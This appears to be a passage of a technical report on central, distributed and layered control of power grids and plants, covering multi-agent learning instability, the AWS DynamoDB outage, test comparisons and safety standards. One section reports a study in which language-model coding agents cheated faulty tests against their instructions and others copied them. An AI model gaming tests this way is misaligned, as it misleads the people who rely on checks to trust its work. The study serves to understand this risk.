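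A stranger strategy does much better. The first controller in effect uses the physical quantity to send the second a message, moving the quantity to +5 if it starts above zero and to −5 if it starts below. The second controller can almost always tell +5 from −5 despite the noise, and can then remove the whole deviation. The penalty for the first controller's corrections is about 0.40, and almost no error remains.

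Two engineers working separately would probably not find this strategy. In the best linear pair, each controller is already the best response to the other, so the engineers can improve the result only by changing both at once. Witsenhausen's point was that linear rules, which are optimal for a single controller in problems of this type, can be far from optimal when two controllers have different information.

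Splitting the information in this problem increases the control penalty but does not make the system unstable. The simplest remedy is a communication link that lets the first controller send its measurement to the second. The first then does nothing, the second cancels the deviation exactly, and the penalty falls to zero. This favours distributed control over decentralised control, although the controllers then depend on the link.

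### Controllers that learn at the same time

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the equipment will respond to an action the same way over time. This is false when several controllers learn at once, because each controller's environment includes the others, whose behavior changes as they learn.

Suppose each disturbance leaves the island grid from earlier 3 megawatts short, and the controllers of the gas plant and the battery each learn from the last disturbance how much power to add. Each measures a shortage of 3 megawatts and learns to supply 3. In the next disturbance they supply 6 between them, so each measures a surplus of 3 and learns to supply nothing. The shortage then returns, even though both controllers learned correctly from what they measured.

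If each moves only halfway, they add 1.5 megawatts each and the problem is solved. In general, let *n* controllers each close a fraction β of the gap they see. Together they close *n*β of it, so each round multiplies the gap by

1 − *n*β

The gap shrinks only if *n*β is less than 2. If two controllers each correct for half the gap, they close it in one round. If ten do the same, they multiply the gap by −4 each round, so a shortage of 3 megawatts becomes a surplus of 12 and then a shortage of 48, or as much as the equipment can deliver. With a hundred controllers, each must correct for less than 2% of the gap per round. So a learning speed that passes every test with two controllers can fail badly with ten. The slow agents in the simulated British homes stabilized for much the same reason.

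*Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees* (Abdirash and Cui, 2025) reflects this difficulty in its table of control methods for small direct-current grids. The table lists centralised reinforcement learning as providing stability after both small and large disturbances, and decentralised reinforcement learning as providing neither. Each entry is based on a single published controller, so the table is a rough guide to the field and doesn't prove that stable decentralised learning is impossible.

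Owners can reduce the problem by updating a few controllers at a time, in small steps. They can also train all the controllers together in a simulator and freeze them before use, although it is then hard to tell how much each one contributed to a good result. Either way, retraining one controller changes the conditions under which its neighbours passed their tests. If an owner retrains each of a thousand controllers once a month, on random days, every controller's surroundings change about 33 times a day.

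### Redundant programs that collided

Backup controllers can interfere with one another even if they don't learn. On 19 October 2025, a fault of this kind in ordinary automation disrupted Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, for more than 14 hours.

The trouble began in the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the service can survive the loss of any of them.

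Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. That night, one Enactor passed this check and then ran unusually slowly. In the meantime, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the latest. The slow Enactor then reached the main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the time but was now out of date. At the same time, the second Enactor was cleaning up old plans, and it deleted the slow Enactor's plan because that plan was many versions old.

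The main address for DynamoDB in the region no longer pointed to any servers. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three Enactors could update, so engineers had to repair the records by hand, which took over two and a half hours.

Other systems then had trouble recovering. The programs that manage AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to all of those at once. They made so many attempts that these timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart some of the programs. Later, automatic health checks alternated between "failed" and "healthy" for machines that were working, which took useful capacity out of service. Engineers restored it by switching off the automatic response to failed checks.

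On a power grid, the equivalent would be two redundant dispatch computers, one of which is slow and sends a gas plant an hour-old order to shut down. Each computer should check that its order is still current when it acts, and no computer should be able to delete the order in force. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A similar limit would be useful on a grid, because it works even when nobody has foreseen the fault.

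### Agents that copied one another

Language-model agents can read one another's work, which gives bad behaviour another way to spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems. Programming has little in common with moving a valve, so the results are not direct evidence about plant controllers.

Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but it cheated if it wrote code to get past the test, which its instructions forbade. In one experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

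Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Over five rounds, each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

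Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%.

Some models never copied the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even in the susceptible model, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

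Droop controllers cannot pick up behavior like this because they read only the frequency. The risk is greater for the language-model agents that utilities have begun to test as advisers. If several agents draft switching plans and share a log, the others might copy a plan that got past a faulty safety check. An owner could keep rejected plans out of the shared log and test the agents together as well as individually, since Vaid found that the same model behaved very differently in a group.

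### Local rules that are stable in any number

All these problems have a good answer in principle, which is to choose local rules that stay stable however many controllers follow them. Droop control is the classic example. Let ω be the difference between the grid's frequency and 60 Hz, and let *M* be the grid's inertia. If unit *i* adds *K*ᵢ megawatts for each hertz the frequency falls, then after a brief disturbance

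*M* dω/d*t* = −(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + … + *K*ₙ) ω

The quantity *V* = ½*M*ω² can serve as a Lyapunov function, the shrinking quantity in the stability proofs described earlier. It changes at the rate

d*V*/d*t* = −(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + … + *K*ₙ) ω²

This is never positive, so the frequency always moves back towards 60 Hz. Each new unit adds another negative term, so adding a unit can only help. The units work without information about how many others there are. They respond gradually instead of all at once, and compare the frequency with a fixed value instead of with their neighbours.

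The argument assumes that the units respond instantly. If each responds after a delay τ, its correction may arrive when the frequency has already started to swing the other way. In this simple model the grid is then stable only if

*K*τ/*M* < π/2

where *K* is the sum of all the *K*ᵢ. The island grid has a *K* of 10 megawatts per hertz. If a shortage of 4 megawatts makes its frequency fall by 1 Hz per second, *M* is 4 and the units can tolerate a delay of about 0.63 seconds. If solar panels without inertia replace most of the spinning machines and *M* falls to 1, the limit is about 0.16 seconds. Adding batteries with droop control raises *K* and shortens the permitted delay further. Fast electronics can meet such limits, but somebody has to check that they do.

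Direct-current grids have no frequency, so their droop controllers use voltage instead. Abdirash and Cui consider the usual design of these controllers largely empirical and too cautious. They propose a controller that combines a stability condition for the whole grid with barrier functions (the safety filters described earlier) that keep each unit's voltage or current within limits.

The stability part works by counting energy. Every power source and the load get their own quantity, similar to *V* above, that measures how much energy their deviations from the target represent. For a source with capacitance *C* and a line with inductance *L*, it is

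*H* = ½*C*(*v* − *v*\*)² + ½*L*(*i* − *i*\*)²

where *v* and *i* are the voltage and current and the asterisks mark their target values. Units exchange energy through the grid, but whatever one gives, another receives, so the exchanges cancel when all the quantities are added up. If each controller makes its own unit lose this energy, apart from the exchanges, the total must shrink and the whole grid moves towards its target. Each controller can check its own part using local measurements, and adding another source doesn't upset the sum.

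At every step, the controller picks an action that meets both the stability condition and the safety limits and is as close as possible to what an ordinary stabilising controller would do. If no action meets both, it relaxes the stability condition and keeps the safety limits.

Abdirash and Cui tested the design in a detailed simulation of a grid with two sources and a target of 32 volts. They started the shared connection at 1 volt to imitate the effect of a cyberattack. The grid settled at 32.3 volts and stayed within its safety limits. With an earlier controller that had no barrier functions, the grid ended at 39.6 volts and went outside the limits.

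The proof covers only grids in which every source connects to a single shared point. It also relies on a theorem whose guarantee that the energy shrinks holds only while the barrier functions don't need to intervene. Each unit has to know its target, which depends on the loads and on the resistance of all the lines. When these change, an upper layer has to calculate new targets and send them out, so only the fast control is decentralised.

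A learned controller could supply the proposed action in such a design, but the theorem requires that controller to be stabilising on its own. An owner would have to show that a neural network meets this requirement or use a different proof. Even then, the guarantee would cover voltages and currents, but not a race between two programs that send out targets.

### Central and local authority at once

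The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies need both central and local authority, and that the two conflict. He sorted systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators don't expect and often can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, with little slack and no time to improvise. Power grids were one of his main examples of tight coupling.

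Perrow argued that complex systems need decentralised control, because the people closest to an unexpected problem are best placed to understand it, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, because there is no time for discussion and everybody's actions have to fit together. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control, and he thought no organisation could fully provide them together. He therefore regarded accidents in such systems as normal, meaning that they will happen sooner or later even if everyone does their job.

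His critics pointed to organisations that run such systems with very few accidents. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) describes this reply, known as high reliability theory. These organisations let front-line staff recognise and respond to hazards, while the centre keeps an overview and coordinates. Authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem at hand. The engineer Nancy Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. Each controller, human or automatic, has a model of the process it controls, and accidents become more likely when that model no longer matches the process. This mismatch occurred at AWS when the slow Enactor acted on an out-of-date check.

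Layered control partly avoids Perrow's conflict because local devices act first and central computers correct the result later. This works only if the central computers can still manage the situation after the local devices have acted, which was not the case in the Iberian blackout.

Gazos and colleagues, a group of sociologists and computer scientists, applied these theories to small grids run by AI. They reviewed published proposals and did not test any controllers. They argue that AI can loosen the coupling. For example, a better forecast of demand for the next few hours gives operators time to prepare, and a system that detects faults can isolate them before they spread. But AI also makes the system more complex. And reliable organisations work because people can improvise and hand authority to a colleague in ways nobody planned, whereas AI controllers can only shift control along paths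 their designers laid out in advance.

The designers therefore have to decide beforehand which decisions to make centrally and which to make locally. A central AI system for detecting faults may recognise more types of fault than a simple relay, but it can be too slow for a small grid with little inertia. The researchers suggest adding simple, fast local devices, but acknowledge that these devices and the interactions among them make the system more complex again.

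Gazos and colleagues see the greatest danger in combining several AI systems, because the proposals they reviewed had studied such systems only one at a time. For example, a forecasting system might underestimate the evening's demand because a new housing estate is missing from its training data. Based on that forecast, an energy management system sells the battery's charge in the afternoon. In the evening the wires carry unusual currents, and a fault detector that was not trained on such a pattern disconnects a line. Gazos and colleagues recommend that owners map these dependencies and keep monitoring them, and that a conventional controller or the local units be ready to take over from the top-level AI. There should also be a way to stop the system safely so that people can examine it, which is easier to arrange for a small grid connected to a larger one than for the larger grid itself.

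## How do central, distributed and layered control compare in tests?

Central control usually does slightly better in tests when its information is complete and arrives on time, and local control does better when messages are late. On the hardest grid-switching task, layered designs have lasted longest. But nearly all of these tests are simulations, and none measures how often a design would cause a rare, severe failure.

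### The case for decentralised learning

Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, make the strongest recent case for controllers that both learn and act without a central computer. In their example, each junction in a city has its own traffic-light controller, which observes its own queues and waiting times, and perhaps its neighbours' current signals, and learns when to change the lights. The controller occasionally shares what it has learned with neighbouring junctions, for instance by averaging its neural network's internal numbers with theirs. Ding and Pournaras call this decentralised, but it is closer to what engineers call distributed control because the junctions exchange messages.

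Supporters of distributed control give several reasons for preferring it. The work is easy to divide as a city or grid grows. Companies don't have to hand over sensitive operating data. If one junction's controller fails, the others keep working, whereas the loss of a central computer could stop them all. After an accident changes the traffic, neighbouring controllers can adapt to the new conditions and to one another.

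*Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) supports part of this case. Voltage controllers that used their own meter data trained in about a third of the time central training took, and no data had to leave the site. Ding and Pournaras offer an argument and a research agenda but no measurements. They say the approach will work only if researchers solve the problems of credit assignment and communication.

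Credit assignment means working out how much each controller contributed to a result. If the queue at a junction keeps growing, the junction's own lights may be badly timed, the previous junction may be releasing too many cars, or the road ahead may be full. A controller that measures only the queue can't distinguish these causes, so it may change timings that were already good. It can also improve its own score by passing a traffic jam on to the next junction.

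A central trainer can deal with this by asking what would have happened if one controller had acted differently. Let *G* be the reward for the whole network and *a* the actions of all the controllers. The credit for controller *i* is then

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*a*) − *G*(*a*, but with a standard action for *i*)

Suppose a junction keeps its lights green for ten seconds longer than usual. This shortens its own queue by 8 cars but lengthens the queue at the next junction by 12. The first junction's local reward rises by 8, but its credit is −4 because the two queues together grow by 4 cars. Only a trainer with information about both junctions can calculate this credit.

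Power grids have the same difficulty. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026) points out that working out how to adjust each voltage controller's settings normally requires a model of the whole network or communication across it.

Communication matters more here than in ordinary distributed control, because the controllers need messages to learn as well as to act. A storm that cuts the links between them would interrupt their learning just when conditions are changing most.

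### Training together, acting apart

Most researchers avoid both problems through central training with decentralised execution. They train the controllers together in a simulator, where the training program has all the information and can calculate how much each controller contributed to the result. Engineers then install the controllers at separate sites, where they act on local measurements.

This removes the central computer from daily operation, but the controllers still come from one training run. If the simulator makes batteries respond faster than real ones do, a thousand battery controllers may all learn to correct too strongly. The training run is a shared cause in the beta-factor model described earlier. Learning at separate sites would reduce this risk but not remove it, because if neighbouring junctions average their neural networks, a fault learned at one can spread to the others.

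The controllers share even more if they all use the same neural network, which is a common way to speed up training. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this and other training choices in 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, including voltage control and traffic lights. They trained groups of controllers without disturbances, then exposed them to 13 kinds of disturbance, such as noisy measurements and faulty actions.

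Groups of controllers often performed worse when they shared one policy, both in normal operation and during disturbances. Li and colleagues suggest that different places on a grid need different strategies, and that a shared policy is more vulnerable when a disturbance affects other controllers. They still recommend a shared policy for controllers with identical jobs.

They also found that success against one kind of disturbance did not predict success against another. Groups that coped with faulty actions could fail when their measurements were noisy, and some that coped with a small disturbance to every controller failed when a large one hit a single controller. So an owner who has tested the loss of one controller can't assume that the group would withstand a fault in all of them. The experiments did not include a single central controller, so they don't show whether one would have done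 better.

### One controller or several for switching a grid

de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, made a more direct comparison. Two of them work for the grid operator TenneT. Their controllers had to relieve overloaded lines on a simulated 14-bus grid by changing the connections inside substations. Each run lasted up to 28 days of grid time and ended early if the grid blacked out. In the harder version, an opponent program kept disconnecting one of four lines for four hours at a time.

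The researchers tested a single learned controller against layered designs, in which each region's controller proposes a change and a coordinator picks one proposal. Some designs used "greedy" controllers, which don't learn but simulate every possible action one step ahead and choose the one that results in the lowest load on the most heavily loaded line. The table shows the average survival time, converted to days, for the best trained version of each design.

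| Design | Days survived, no forced outages | Days survived, forced outages |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Single learned controller | 23.4 | 1.8 |
| Single greedy controller | 26.8 | 2.2 |
| Learned regional controllers, learned coordinator | 26.1 | 3.9 |
| Greedy regional controllers, learned coordinator | 27.3 | 3.2 |
| Learned regional controllers, rule-based coordinator | 5.3 | not tested |

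With forced outages, the best layered design kept the grid running about twice as long as the single learned controller did. The grid still blacked out after four days on average, and the design's results varied widely from run to run. On a smaller 5-bus grid, the single controller kept the grid running through every test, so dividing the work showed an advantage only on the larger grid.

The last row suggests that dividing the work wasn't enough, because the learned regional controllers did no better than taking no action when they had a rule-based coordinator. Every regional controller received measurements from the whole grid, and a single coordinator made the final choice. The experiment therefore compares central control with layered control, and the coordinator is still a single point of failure. de Mol and colleagues did not test what happens when the coordinator or a regional controller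 stops working.

Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025), in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, gave their controllers less information. Each of the 20 lines on a 14-bus grid had its own controller, and a manager chose which one should act. A shared neural network gave each controller a summary of conditions on nearby lines. Without this network, the grid survived an average of 1,206 steps in validation runs, compared with 998 for taking no action. A version that kept the network but lacked another training aid survived 5,667. The separate controllers were of little use without the shared network, and a fault in it could cause errors in all 20.

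Survival figures also depend heavily on the disturbance. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a single learned controller on a 14-bus grid survived about 95% as long as usual while a second program perturbed the system. In de Mol and colleagues' test, the single controller lost 92% of its survival time when an opponent disconnected lines. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that single learned controllers facing an opponent survived less than 5% of the steps and never completed a run.

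Some tests use larger grids. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes a 118-bus grid on which an opponent can disconnect a line in each of three areas at once. The study's 14-bus grid has 209 possible switching actions, while its 36-substation grid has 66,978.

### How much is communication worth?

Switching decisions come every few minutes, but voltage control has to be much faster. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared different amounts of communication on a simulated 49-bus model of a university campus in San Diego. Thirteen solar generators each had a neural network that adjusted reactive power. The researchers trained all 13 networks centrally to imitate an optimisation program with complete information about the grid.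 They then measured a combined penalty for voltage errors and power losses over one day.

Without any communication, the controllers reduced this cost by 67.5% compared with no control. Communication within small groups increased the reduction to 68.1%, and communication between all 13 controllers increased it to 70.6%. The optimisation program itself reduced the cost by 80.8%. Local measurements therefore provided most of the benefit, at least on this grid and this day.

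Communication also made the controllers slightly less sensitive to measurement errors. Random errors of 1% raised the cost by 0.4% without communication and by 0.1% with full communication. But the researchers did not cut any links or send false readings. A controller trained to use its neighbours' readings might do worse than a purely local one if those readings stopped arriving.

In *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through*, Xie, Cui and Wierman (2025) measured the effect of late messages. They simulated a 91-megawatt data centre on a 14-bus grid that loses a 100-megawatt generator. Without voltage control, the data centre disconnected within a second and the voltage jumped to 10% above normal, much as in the Virginia events. They then used the site's batteries, cooling equipment and computers to support its internal voltage.

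A central computer calculated the best response for all the equipment at once, but its orders arrived 50 milliseconds late. The local controllers updated every 5 milliseconds, each using only its own voltage. Both arrangements kept the data centre connected.

| Arrangement | Largest voltage error | Average voltage error |
|---|---|---|
| Central, 50-millisecond delay | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Local | 8.7% | 1.6% |
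| Central, 200-millisecond delay | 11.7% | 3.9% |

At the shorter delay, central control limited the worst dip better, but local control had the smaller average error. At the longer delay, central control was worse on both measures. The local controllers couldn't reduce the first dip by correcting more strongly, because their corrections add up and could make the voltage unstable. None of these controllers used reinforcement learning, but a learned central controller would also have to wait for its measurements.

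### When a controller fails or receives false data

Only a few comparisons include broken controllers, and their results conflict. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) reports that when some of the learned controllers on a small grid failed, costs rose only slightly because the others adapted locally. A conventional optimisation program had the lowest average cost in the study's tests, but it did not secure the emergency supply because it kept the battery half full whether or not a power cut was coming.

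*Learning to crawl* (2025) found the opposite in a simulated crawling robot with 12 suckers. When one random sucker failed, centrally controlled robots lost less than 10% of their performance and robots with distributed control lost about 20%. When the sucker at the head failed, fully distributed control lost 60%, while the most robust central design lost less than 20%. A central controller can coordinate the remaining suckers around the broken one. However, the tests did not include a failure of the central controller itself, which is the failure people fear most from central control.

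In *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control*, Rafy, Patari and Srivastava (2026) let controllers switch between control arrangements when something goes wrong. They ran voltage controllers on small physical computers connected to a simulated distribution grid. Each controller could follow central commands, coordinate with its neighbours, join a temporary zone with an elected leader, or act alone.

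Each controller calculates how unusual its own readings are and how strongly its neighbours seem to be affected. If its readings are very unusual, it stops relying on the others and follows a simple local rule. If closely connected neighbours are affected, they form a zone. If the neighbours are affected and the voltage or the equipment's spare capacity is also a problem, control moves to the centre.

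A sudden change of arrangement could itself disturb the grid, so the controllers blend the old and new commands:

command = (1 − *b*) × old command + *b* × new command

Here *b* rises gradually from 0 to 1. If the old arrangement sets an inverter to supply 10 units of reactive power and the new one sets it to absorb 10, a ten-step transition changes its output by 2 units per step. A timer also prevents the controllers from switching back and forth.

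Rafy and colleagues tested three disturbances:

- They corrupted the voltage readings from one zone. Under central control alone, the voltage swung repeatedly. When the controllers could switch, the affected zone took over its own control and the voltage settled.
- They disrupted communication across several zones, and the controllers moved from distributed to central control. The system stayed steady with or without the move, so the main benefit was less message traffic. This response also works only if messages can still reach the centre.
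- They sent false voltage readings to one controller. It detected them and fell back to its local rule, while its neighbour carried on as before. The voltage at the attacked site was better than without this response.

Three cases are too few to show how often the controllers would choose the wrong arrangement. The program that detects unusual readings was trained on normal operation, so every controller might misclassify a real but unfamiliar storm as an attack. All of them could then stop coordinating at the same moment.

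### Why grids already use layers

Large grids use a fixed version of this idea to control frequency, with the governor, automatic generation control and dispatch layers described earlier. The fastest layer needs no messages, and the slower ones have time to collect information from a wider area.

Automatic generation control also contains a simple answer to the credit-assignment problem. On a grid divided into areas, operators calculate an area control error for each one:

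area control error = unplanned exports + *B* × frequency error

where *B* is how many megawatts the area's own local response provides for each hertz. Suppose two connected areas each have a *B* of 1,500 megawatts per hertz, and the northern one loses a 300-megawatt plant. The frequency falls by 0.1 Hz, so each area's generators add 150 megawatts. The south exports its extra 150 to the north.

The north's error is −150 − 150 = −300 megawatts, exactly what it lost. The south's is 150 − 150 = 0. Each area's controller can calculate its error from the frequency and the power flows at its own borders, so the north replaces the lost plant's output and the south leaves its long-term output unchanged. The method works because frequency is nearly the same everywhere and the local response is predictable. Overloaded lines and local voltage problems have no equally simple formula, which is one reason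 researchers try machine learning for these problems.

Layers can still fail together. In *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (2025), a simulated attacker who controlled 60% of demand made the grid unstable. Adding automatic generation control delayed the instability slightly, and adding under-frequency relays delayed it further, but neither prevented it. In a different type of attack, the results suggest that automatic generation control helped the attacker.

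A learned controller could replace part of any layer, but the risks differ by layer. In the fastest layer, it could set how a battery or inverter responds to local measurements. Droop control already does much of this job with a simple rule. Thousands of devices with the same training could make the same mistake within a second, too quickly for a person to step in.

In the middle layer, a learned controller could replace automatic generation control, as in Shamseldein's simulations. If it stopped sending orders, governors would keep the frequency steady but off target while operators restored the old program. Wrong orders would be more dangerous than none, so the controller would need limits or a runtime shield. It would also have to outperform conventional methods that are better than automatic generation control. *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient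 Frequency Safety* (2025) describes one such method, which uses only local measurements and messages between neighbours. The method needs no training, and the paper proves that it is stable and keeps the frequency within safe limits during a disturbance.

Dispatch leaves the most time for a person to check a learned controller's plan, but a bad plan can leave a whole region without reserves. Yin, Zhang and colleagues combine dispatch with local control in *Scalable Power Dispatch Automation Methods Based on Artificial Intelligence*. Regional controllers send out prices, and a learned controller at each device uses the price and its own measurements to choose an action. With 500 devices, a decision took 7.5 milliseconds. The device controllers act separately, but they are trained centrally and respond to the same kind of signal, so a wrong price could cause many of them to act wrongly at once.

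### What survival times and costs leave out

Even a perfect score in these tests would be weak evidence of safety. De Mol and colleagues had about 200 test scenarios for the 14-bus grid, covering roughly 15 years of grid time. By the 3/*T* rule from the section on testing, a controller that survived all of them would have shown only that blackouts happen less than about once in five years, and a rate close to that limit would be terrible for a national grid.

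Differences in training can also be mistaken for differences between arrangements. Li and colleagues improved robustness by an average of 35%, and recovery after disturbances by 60%, just by choosing better training settings for each task. A team that tunes one design more carefully than the others could therefore make either one controller or many look safer. De Mol and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same method to search for good settings for each design.

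A fairer safety test would give every arrangement the same equipment and the same faults. Ding and Pournaras want future tests to include lost communication, failed controllers, abnormal conditions and attacks. Tests of central and layered control should include failure of the central computer or coordinator. For controllers that trained together, testers should also install the same faulty update on all of them, because breaking them one at a time would not show what happens when they all make the same mistake.

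## Which safety standards apply to an AI controller in a factory or process plant?

The standards that apply depend on the controller's job. They require far less of a controller that only runs the process than of one that performs a safety function. For a safety function, the owner has to justify every stage of the controller's development, and engineers haven't yet agreed on how to do that for most neural networks. Almost every owner therefore uses learned controllers only for ordinary control. Google, ENEOS Materials and Aramco all kept their existing safeguards when they let learned controllers operate equipment.

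### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software, and committees for particular industries base their own standards on it. An owner who follows it starts with the hazards rather than the controller, working out what could go wrong, how often it would happen without the safety function, and how often would be tolerable. The gap between the expected and tolerable rates determines the required safety integrity level (SIL).

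Suppose the reactor's owner will tolerate a burst tank once in 200,000 years. The learned controller makes a dangerous error once in ten years, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. If *P* is the chance that the automatic shutdown fails when needed, and the failures are independent, then

0.1 per year × *P* × 1/100 ≤ 1/200,000 per year, so *P* ≤ 1/200

The shutdown therefore needs SIL 2.

However, the owner would need 30 failure-free years of testing to support a rate of one error in ten years. Three such years would support only a rate of one error per year. The shutdown would then have to fail no more than one time in 2,000, which requires SIL 3. An owner with weak evidence about the learned controller can still use it, but needs more expensive safety equipment.

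The rest of IEC 61508 covers the life of the shutdown system, from specification to dismantling. Engineers have to produce evidence at each stage, and people who did not do the work have to check it. For hardware that wears out, the engineers calculate a probability of failure. They can't do this for design mistakes, such as errors in software, so the standard grades the methods that developers use to avoid them. Anyone who wants to change the system later must first analyse the effects, then repeat every stage the change affects.

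### What if the controller were the shutdown?

Suppose the owner wants a neural network to decide when to shut off the chemical feed. It could use dozens of readings and might detect a runaway reaction long before the temperature reaches 100 °C.

By the rule from the section on testing, handling about 600 demands on a test rig without a failure would show that the network fails less than one time in 200. The engineers must also show that these tests resemble real emergencies and that the network's developers used suitably strict methods. At SIL 2, these two requirements are bigger obstacles than the number of tests. Some of the strict methods, such as tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out, don't work for a neural network.

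The current edition (IEC, 2010) came out when few engineers were considering neural networks for this kind of job. One of its tables rates techniques for designing software, and it marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Developers may still use the technique if they can justify it to the assessor. The entry covers only software that diagnoses and corrects faults while a system is running, though people often cite it as general advice against AI. The 2010 edition still doesn't offer developers of a learned shutdown function any easier route to compliance.

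### Process plants

IEC 61511 adapts the general standard to refineries, chemical works and similar plants, so the reactor's owner would mostly use this one. The full set the IEC (2026) issued in June has 1,411 pages in English and French.

The owner has to either keep the safety instrumented system separate from ordinary control or engineer the whole control system to the safety standard. Few owners would want to do the latter for a controller they plan to retrain.

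IEC 61511 also limits how much credit an ordinary control system can receive for preventing accidents. Suppose the reactor's cooling pump fails once every ten years. The learned controller detects the failure and cuts the feed in 99 out of 100 such cases, so the reactor overheats once every 1,000 years. The owner may claim only a tenfold reduction in risk, to one overheating every 100 years. To claim more, the owner has to treat the controller as a safety system. If the controller itself caused the overheating, the owner can't count on the same controller to correct it.

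The cap seems well suited to learned controllers because the owner's safety case doesn't depend on a figure such as 99 out of 100, which may come from a simulator that leaves out the worst cases.

### Machines and robots

ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. It grades them from performance level *a* to *e*. Level *d* allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same as SIL 2. Designers must also choose a suitable structure, for example one in which no single fault can disable the safety function. IEC 62061 is similar but uses SILs. The IEC (2026) issued an updated version in March with rules on how independent the people who verify the software must be.

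Makers of industrial robots use these grades when they follow ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and the cell it works in. The new edition states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly than the previous one.

Suppose a learned controller plans the movements of a robot arm that picks parts from a bin. A laser scanner watches the floor and stops the arm when somebody approaches. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves at up to 1 metre per second, and stopping takes half a second, the scanner must react when the person is at least

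(1.6 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.3 metres

away. This calculation uses the arm's maximum speed, which a separate safety function enforces, so it holds whatever movement the learned controller chooses. The owner can retrain the controller without repeating the calculation. If a neural network had to recognise the person in a camera image, however, it would be part of the safety function and would have to meet the required performance level itself.

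### Sorting AI by its use and its technology

Technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) was an early attempt to connect these standards with AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. The report divides these three situations into usage levels, and the table shows how they apply to the reactor.

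| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within a safety function | A neural network decides when to shut off the feed |
| A2 | Supports a safety function without making its decisions | A neural network looks for faults in the shutdown's thermometer |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers to develop a safety function | A language model drafts the shutdown's program |
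| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A separate program forecasts sales of the product |

The learned controller on the cooling valve is at level C because the shutdown has to act more often if the controller runs the reactor hot.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify other methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, nobody knows of such methods. A tiny neural network that engineers can verify completely might be in class I, and a larger one with good tests and proofs might be in class II. A language model that could shut down the reactor would probably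 be in class III.

The report contains only advice. ISO and the IEC are preparing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, to follow it. Part 1, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024, is to contain the requirements. Part 3, with examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers the same three situations as the report and adds the use of AI to verify safety functions.

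BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft general part of the next edition of IEC 61508, applies the standard as it stands to class I technology, but applies it to class II only with the extra requirements in TS 22440. A developer who wants to use a class II neural network in a shutdown will therefore need both documents. The draft makes no such provision for class III, although engineers may still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs class III software.

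The IEC (2026) closed the final vote on the new edition on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The IEC's list of changes suggests that the edition will add few requirements for AI, since it clarifies the scope and refers readers to other guidance. But it sets more detailed requirements for the competence of the people involved and the independence of those who check their work.

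### The European Union's Machinery Regulation

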